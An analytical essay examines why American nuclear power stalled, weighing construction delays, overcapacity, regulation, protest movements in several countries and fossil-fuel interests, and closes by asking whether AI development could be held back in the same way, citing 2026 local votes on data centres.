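Delay was expensive because utilities borrowed heavily to build reactors and earned nothing from them until they ran. Take an invented plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion, meaning its cost if the utility could build it at once and pay no interest. Suppose the utility spends the same amount at the end of each year for T years and pays interest at a rate r. When the plant opens, it has cost the overnight figure multiplied by

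((1 + r)^T − 1) / (rT).

At 10% interest, a plant that would cost $1 billion without interest costs about $1.29 billion if the utility builds it in six years and $1.78 billion if it takes twelve, even though the steel and concrete are the same.

A delay also costs more when it comes late. A long wait for the first permit adds relatively little interest, because the utility has not yet spent much. If the utility instead builds the plant in six years and then waits another six for permission to run it, the $1.29 billion grows to about $2.28 billion. This is why Seabrook's late delay hurt its owners so badly, and why an opponent with a veto at the end of the process was more dangerous to a utility than one with a veto at the beginning.

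A delay has the same financial effect whoever causes it, and utilities caused much of the delay themselves. The trade magazine *Electrical World* estimated that 36% of the reactors under construction fell behind schedule in 1974. Montgomery and Quirk report that in most of these cases the utility had chosen to slow construction, by two years on average.

### Too much capacity and bad estimates

Utilities slowed down because they no longer needed the electricity so soon. Demand had grown by about 7% a year since 1960, and planners assumed it would go on doubling every decade. After the oil shock, growth fell to around 3%. Utilities normally aim to have 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour of the year, but Koomey and Hultman show that they had 27% more in 1974 and 35% more in 1975. The surplus lasted into the 1980s. Few companies in that position would order a huge plant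 that took ten years to build. Coal orders also stayed low in 1975 and 1976, which suggests that utilities were avoiding new plants in general, not just reactors.

Utilities were also short of money. In March 1973 Georgia's main utility put off two reactors after state regulators refused to let it raise prices. Rising interest rates better explain why utilities later abandoned plants than why they didn't order new ones, because rates peaked, at about 20%, only between 1979 and 1981.

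Utilities had also ordered many of their reactors based on misleading prices. From late 1962 to mid-1966, General Electric and Westinghouse sold "turnkey" plants, delivered ready to run at a fixed price. They set the price far too low in the hope of starting a boom, and according to The New Atlantis they lost more than a billion dollars. Utilities assumed these prices reflected the real cost, and they kept buying after the manufacturers stopped offering them, under contracts that made the buyer pay for overruns. Plants ordered in 1965 and 1966 cost about twice the original estimate. Those ordered in 1967 and 1968 that were completed cost two and a half to three times as much as planned. New rules caused some of the overrun, but utilities had probably budgeted too little from the start.

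The industry made this worse by growing too fast. Typical reactors went from about 600 megawatts in the mid-1960s to 1,000 or more a decade later, before anyone had much experience of running the smaller ones. Builders sometimes started construction with only 10% of the design finished. In *Collapse of an Industry* (1988), the sociologist John Campbell uses documents, interviews and a comparison with three European countries to trace these failures to how the American industry was organised. Dozens of utilities bought different designs from competing manufacturers, nobody could impose a standard, and American courts and agencies were open enough to give critics many chances to intervene. Campbell argues that protest mattered mainly because the industry was already fragile.

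For a while, the environmental movement even helped sell reactors. New air pollution rules made coal plants look expensive or unacceptable in many places, which Montgomery and Quirk give as one reason for the surge of nuclear orders in the early 1970s.

### The case that regulation was decisive

*Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke 2026) makes a strong case that regulation was the main reason American reactors became so expensive. It relies on *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus 2016), which collected costs for 349 reactors and found much milder increases in many other countries. American reactors under construction at the time of Three Mile Island and later completed had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Overnight cost excludes interest, so high interest rates can't directly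 explain the increase. Pielke concludes that builders were redesigning plants and redoing finished work to satisfy new rules. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* accuses pro-nuclear progressives of denying regulation's role because they would rather blame a lack of standard designs.

This is persuasive about the plants caught in the middle, but the 2.8 figure reflects more than regulation. The later plants also tended to be bigger and more complicated, and some utilities were deliberately building slowly. Utilities pay engineers, guards and supervisors for longer on a slow project, and those wages count towards the overnight cost.

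*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divides the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compares 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. Pielke links much of this to changing rules, and he has some support. In 1988, the government database behind the figures listed a mixture of causes, most of them new regulations or the industry's reactions to them. The 72% shows what utilities spent the extra money on, but not how much they would have saved under stable rules.

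Eash-Gates and colleagues also estimated that safety requirements account for about a third of the increase in the direct cost of the containment building up to 2017. This figure is easy to misuse because that cost was only 3% to 4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987, and four-fifths of the increase came after 1987, mostly because Westinghouse adopted a new design with a much thicker steel shell. For the years up to 1987, they found that falling productivity was the main problem. Workers installed 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour than in 1976. Inspections explain part of this decline, but in a survey of six sites, workers attributed 27% of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools, which is largely a failure of management.

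The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island remains the best candidate for a single decisive event. Koomey and Hultman doubt that it was decisive, because about 40% of all reactor cancellations came before 1979. Walker also concluded in *Three Mile Island* (2004) that the industry was in serious trouble before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, reply that the later cancellations were of a different kind. A utility needs a strong reason to abandon a partly built plant, and utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident.

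Poberejsky and Gex estimate that without the accident the United States would have about 200 more reactors today. They use a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other countries chosen to resemble the United States before 1979, and attribute the later gap to the accident. The estimate is probably much too high. Reactors take so long to build that orders from before 1975 still made American construction look healthy in 1979. A mixture of countries that matched that construction record could keep building, while the United States already had almost no new orders. The estimate would then include the effects of a slump that began four years before the accident.

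Most of this evidence on regulation concerns plants that utilities had already ordered, and activists probably had their largest effect on those plants. A changed rule or another year of hearings could be enough to make a utility cancel a plant if it was short of money and had more capacity than it needed. But utilities had 35% more capacity than they needed at peak in 1975, so they would probably have stopped ordering new reactors for several years even without any opposition.

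## What comparisons between plants and countries show

The American record alone can't show how many reactors utilities would have finished without opposition, but comparisons between plants and countries offer partial evidence. If protest held nuclear power back, reactors should have fared worse where protesters were stronger or had more ways to influence the decision.

The main weakness of this test is that protesters choose where to protest. A plant that is late and over budget gives them more to complain about, and its owner is easier to beat, so opposition may gather around projects that would have failed anyway. That would make protest look more effective than it was. The test can also understate the effect of protest, because a utility that expects a fight may never propose a plant, and nobody keeps a list of plants that were never announced.

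### Plants in the same country

American plants all faced the same oil shock and federal regulator, which makes them easier to compare with one another than with foreign plants. Aldrich and Berndt (2016), in *Power to the People or Regulatory Ratcheting?*, collected data on 228 communities where companies tried to site a commercial reactor between 1954 and 1996. They recorded the regulations, the type of reactor, and each county's population and politics, then used statistics to look for factors associated with completion or cancellation.

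Companies completed barely half of the reactor projects they announced, and the rest failed for various reasons. A group that fought a cancelled reactor may have won, but the cancellation alone is weak evidence that it did.

Like Cohen's study of licensing hearings, a comparison of counties misses the cost of any rule that activists won for every reactor, such as environmental review.

### Access to decisions

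Countries differ in more ways than counties do, so comparing them gives researchers more variation to study but also more ways to reach a wrong conclusion. In the best-known such comparison, *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt examined France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany, where movements with similar aims were active at about the same time. He looked to political institutions to explain the movements' different results, asking whether outsiders could get their demands into the system through parties, legislatures and courts, and whether the government could carry out its decisions.

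| Country | Open to outside demands | Government's ability to carry out policy | Effect on nuclear policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Strong | Government changed its policy |
| United States | Yes | Weak | Delay and stalemate |
| West Germany | No | Weak | Delay and stalemate |
| France | No | Strong | Little |

Kitschelt argued that political access shaped movements' tactics as well as their results. American and Swedish activists could lobby, sue or campaign in a referendum, while the French and West Germans relied more on marches and site occupations. If he was right, a huge demonstration may mean that a movement has few other ways to be heard, and crowd size is a poor guide to a movement's influence.

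The theory fits the four countries, perhaps too neatly. Its two yes-or-no questions make four combinations, and each combination has only one country in it. The comparison therefore can't show whether, for example, a closed system with a strong government usually defeats its protesters or France was special for some other reason.

In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb complains that researchers keep returning to these same four countries. He studied 18 industrialised democracies and compared the nuclear capacity each had planned with what it built before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Institutions still mattered, but so did public opinion, splits among political leaders, and how ambitious the movement's goal was. He had expected protesters to do better where they only had to keep nuclear power out, as in Denmark, Ireland and Norway, than where reactors were already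 running. Earlier studies had found only weak or contradictory evidence that a movement's strength made much difference by itself.

Comparing what was built with what was planned tends to overstate the protesters' effect, though, because planners in many countries overestimated electricity demand and would have built less than they intended even if nobody had objected. Kolb acknowledges that some scholars doubt protest caused the cutbacks at all, and he uses case studies to trace how it could have, through disruption, the courts or politicians' fear of voters.

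*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* also finds that access matters. Worldwide, decentralised government tends to make power plants slower and more expensive to build, especially in highly democratic countries. This holds for coal plants and dams as well as reactors, so giving more people a say seems to slow large construction projects in general, not only those the anti-nuclear movement opposes.

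### France and Germany

French and German activists protested together in the mid-1970s against a reactor planned at Wyhl, on the German bank of the Rhine, according to *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* (Kirchhof, 2020). Protesters occupied the site in 1975, a court halted construction, and the utility never built the plant. On the French bank, activists had been fighting a plant at Fessenheim since the early 1970s, but its reactors started up in 1977.

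The French government responded to the 1973 oil crisis with a plan to generate most of the country's electricity from reactors. Jeffrey Heninger explains in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), AI Impacts' comparison of national nuclear policies, that the government announced the plan without public or parliamentary debate. One state-owned utility then built the plants. In 1977 tens of thousands of people marched on the site of an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville, where police clashed with them and a protester died, but construction continued. French protesters occasionally won, as when François Mitterrand cancelled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany after becoming president in 1981, but nuclear power still came to supply about 70% of French electricity.

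German opponents had more ways to influence nuclear policy. State governments and administrative courts could delay a plant, and proportional representation allowed a small party to win seats. The Greens, who grew partly out of the campaigns against reactors, entered the national parliament in 1983. No company started building a new German reactor after 1982, which Heninger attributes to regulatory costs. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, in office from 1998 to 2005, adopted a slow phase-out of nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision in 2010 by extending the plants' lives.

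In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Large protests followed in Germany, the Greens were threatening Merkel's party in state elections, and she decided to close all of Germany's reactors by 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last closures until April 2023.

France kept its reactors after Fukushima, so the accident alone can't explain Germany's exit from nuclear power. It seems to have mattered so much in Germany because an anti-nuclear party was ready to take votes from any government that ignored it. That party existed largely because of a movement that had begun about four decades before the accident.

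Harrison, whose method is described in the section on the Freeze, estimates that protests raised the probability of the German phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. This seems reasonable for the 2011 demonstrations alone, but too low if "protests" includes the whole movement since Wyhl, because without that movement Germany might not have had a strong Green party or an earlier phase-out law for Merkel to return to.

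AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing about half of Germany's reactors led to 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, mainly because power stations burned more coal. By the same estimate, the closures added about $3.4 billion a year in operating and climate costs and saved $0.2 billion on waste and accident risk. Germany is a much better example than the United States for people who warn that activism can do harm, because the movement's influence is easier to trace there and the reactors that closed were already built and working.

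Other countries show that access does not guarantee a victory. Austria completed a reactor but never switched it on, because voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum. In Sweden's referendum two years later, about 40% voted for an immediate phase-out, but the government's plan to keep the reactors for the time being won, and Sweden still has reactors running. Kirchhof's book, which also covers Denmark and Italy, includes only countries that at some point decided to give up nuclear power, so it is more useful for understanding how such decisions came about than why France never made one.

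### Rival energy interests

Andrew Ng has claimed that oil companies created the fear of nuclear power. In a preliminary draft, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) asked a more careful question, whether fossil fuel interests took advantage of Chernobyl. They first compared 34 countries that had ever built a nuclear plant. After the accident, the average democracy added between 0.7 and 1.2 fewer reactors a year than before, depending on the adjustments. In the other countries, the drop was at most 0.3.

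They then looked for the influence of rival industries in two democracies. In the United States, they compared campaign donations from fossil fuel companies with votes in Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more of this money were more likely to vote against nuclear power, particularly when the vote was close. Newspapers that already carried more fossil fuel advertising also printed more anti-nuclear articles after the accident, although the companies did not buy more advertisements. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began making more anti-nuclear speeches. Those sponsored by other unions did not, which makes it less likely that the change only reflected left-wing opinion.

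The British evidence is the most convincing. The miners had just lost a year-long strike against a government that wanted reactors partly to reduce its dependence on miners, so they had an obvious motive to oppose nuclear power. However, this evidence is about coal miners, whereas Ng blamed oil companies.

The study is much weaker as an explanation of what happened to American reactors. It counts reactors in operation, and a reactor that opened in 1986 had usually been ordered more than a decade earlier. American utilities had cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, so the number of new reactors was bound to fall in the late 1980s even without Chernobyl. The donation records start in 1979, after orders had collapsed. Before Chernobyl, politicians who received more fossil fuel money were also less likely to cast anti-nuclear votes.

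*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version, found that the slowdown in democracies was greater where fossil fuel reserves were large. Lobbying could explain this, but so could price, since a country with plenty of cheap coal has less need for reactors.

The influence of activists is also hard to separate from that of rival industries. Makarin and colleagues report that the head of Atlantic Richfield, an oil company, gave $200,000 in 1970 to Friends of the Earth, which opposed nuclear power. Their source is a polemical history of oil politics, and one gift doesn't show that oil money created the movement. Their statistics support a narrower claim, that competitors used public fear once an accident had produced it.

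### Were rising costs inevitable?

Some researchers think reactors become more expensive as an industry builds more of them, a pattern they call negative learning. If the technology itself causes this, neither activists nor regulators deserve much of the blame for high costs. The idea came largely from studies of the United States and France.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus challenged it with their 2016 data on reactors in seven countries. Summarising the findings in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus writes that costs fell in South Korea through almost its entire building programme and rose only mildly in France. Even American costs fell for more than a decade before they began to climb. He concludes that policies and institutions determine how costs change.

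In a 2017 reply, Koomey, Hultman and Arnulf Grubler, whose own research had found the French increases, accused Lovering and colleagues of cherry-picking data and of including early demonstration reactors that are a poor guide to the cost of commercial ones. They also objected to using overnight cost, which leaves out interest.

That objection is particularly important for judging protest, because American intervenors were best at causing delay. Overnight cost is a sensible measure of whether builders are getting better at building, but it understates the harm done by anyone who delays them.

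The demonstration reactors matter less to the main argument, since South Korea's costs fell in ordinary commercial plants. The Korean figures come from the country's own nuclear industry, and a 2013 scandal over counterfeit parts raises the possibility that some of the savings came from poor quality control. But unless the Korean data are badly wrong, steep cost increases were not inevitable.

The comparison with South Korea doesn't show that activists caused the rise in American nuclear costs. South Korea also had a single main buyer, standard designs and crews that moved from one plant to the next, and it was not yet a democracy when its programme began. France had most of the same advantages and gave protesters little access to decision-making, but its costs still rose, though far less than American ones. Some of the American increase would therefore probably have happened without effective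 opposition.

### Could AI stall in the same way?

Heninger uses nuclear power to argue that stopping AI would be less dramatic than many people assume. By his account, American regulators kept tightening the rules until new plants were uneconomic, while other industries went on growing. Someone told in 1978 that no new American reactor project would produce power until 2023 might have guessed that a war or an economic collapse was coming. He offers this history as an answer to people who think a long halt to AI would require a global police state or lead to general stagnation. It is also an answer to critics of regulation who treat a stalled technology as a catastrophe for everyone.

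American society carried on without new reactors, as he says, partly because it had coal and gas to burn and more generating capacity than it needed. Restraint is easier to keep up when few buyers want the product, but AI companies have customers competing for more computing power. The American nuclear slump therefore offers little evidence about whether ordinary regulation could hold AI companies back for decades.

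Heninger also argues that an industry crushed in one country often fails to re-establish itself elsewhere, because clusters of expertise are hard to move. Nuclear power is a mixed example, since France and South Korea kept building reactors after America stopped, and China is building many now. He recognises that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research and that software is easy to copy. But he notes that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the AI hardware supply chain, which gives governments a place to apply pressure.

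Ulrik Horn, who works on biosecurity, doubts that nuclear power is a good comparison for AI. In an online discussion of the claim that overregulation killed the nuclear industry, he described what the same story would look like for AI. Governments would keep changing the rules, companies would have to stop large training runs partway through, and AI would become too expensive to compete with people. Development would not restart when governments relaxed the rules, because the experts would have left and nobody would remember how to build language models at a reasonable cost. Horn finds this hard to believe. He thinks nuclear construction depends much more on its own past than AI does, and that slow vaccine development is a better example of regulation holding back progress.

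This seems correct about the technology. When a country stops building reactors, it loses welders, suppliers and experienced managers, so the next plant costs more. A company that stops training a model can keep the code, the data and a saved copy of the unfinished model. A long pause would still scatter its staff, but other people could learn from their published work.

Horn's point weakens both uses of the nuclear case. Critics of regulation have less reason to fear that a mistaken rule would cripple AI for forty years, because a government could repeal it and companies could recover fairly quickly. That quick recovery also makes it less likely that a temporary pause would last once the law behind it ended, as campaigners might hope.

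### Reactors and data centres

AI's closest equivalent to a reactor is a data centre, a large building full of computers that needs land, water and a great deal of electricity. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and majorities favoured limits in 40 of them, according to a count by the election tracker Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial developments. *Newsweek* also reports 40 of 41 (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), but a Common Dreams article published the day after the vote put the count at 43 of 44 (*Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*, 2026).

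The 40 results against data centres varied in scope and legal force. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and defeated 13 measures that would have helped data centres. The restrictions included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the results were advisory. Ohio held 21 of the votes, and several towns there banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.

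These voters were mostly not asking for an AI pause. Trapnell lists worries about water, noise, land and the electricity grid, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds energy bills and local control. A company can answer some of those complaints by paying for its own power station or choosing a quieter cooling system, but neither should reassure someone who fears that superhuman AI will kill everyone.

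Still, the early campaigns against reactors were also local, and some grew into national movements. Kolb's finding about divided political leaders is relevant because at least one prominent politician has campaigned on the issue. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio that November after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

Local votes can stop a particular data centre, and they can make the next one slower or more expensive to build by forcing companies to look further for a site. But they are less powerful than they were against reactors. A utility has to generate electricity within reach of its customers, so a region that refused a reactor often did without one, but an AI company can train a model almost anywhere with enough power and a fast connection, then offer it to people in the towns that voted against the data centre. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Ballot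 Measures Pass by Wide Margins in Dozens of Communities* notes that the November measures passed in small and rural communities, which leaves developers many other communities to approach.

A local ban cannot affect models that already exist or software improvements that get more out of existing computers. Many places would have to impose bans at once to limit total computing power, and even then companies could build abroad.

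A state has more leverage than a town. California's 1976 waste law blocked new reactors statewide, and a similar law could keep new data centres out of Ohio, where an October 2026 poll found that 71% of residents favoured a temporary ban. If other states passed such laws, computing would become scarcer for a while. To stop companies from training more advanced models, though, a government would have to regulate the training itself, wherever the computers were, and reach an agreement with other countries capable of training them.
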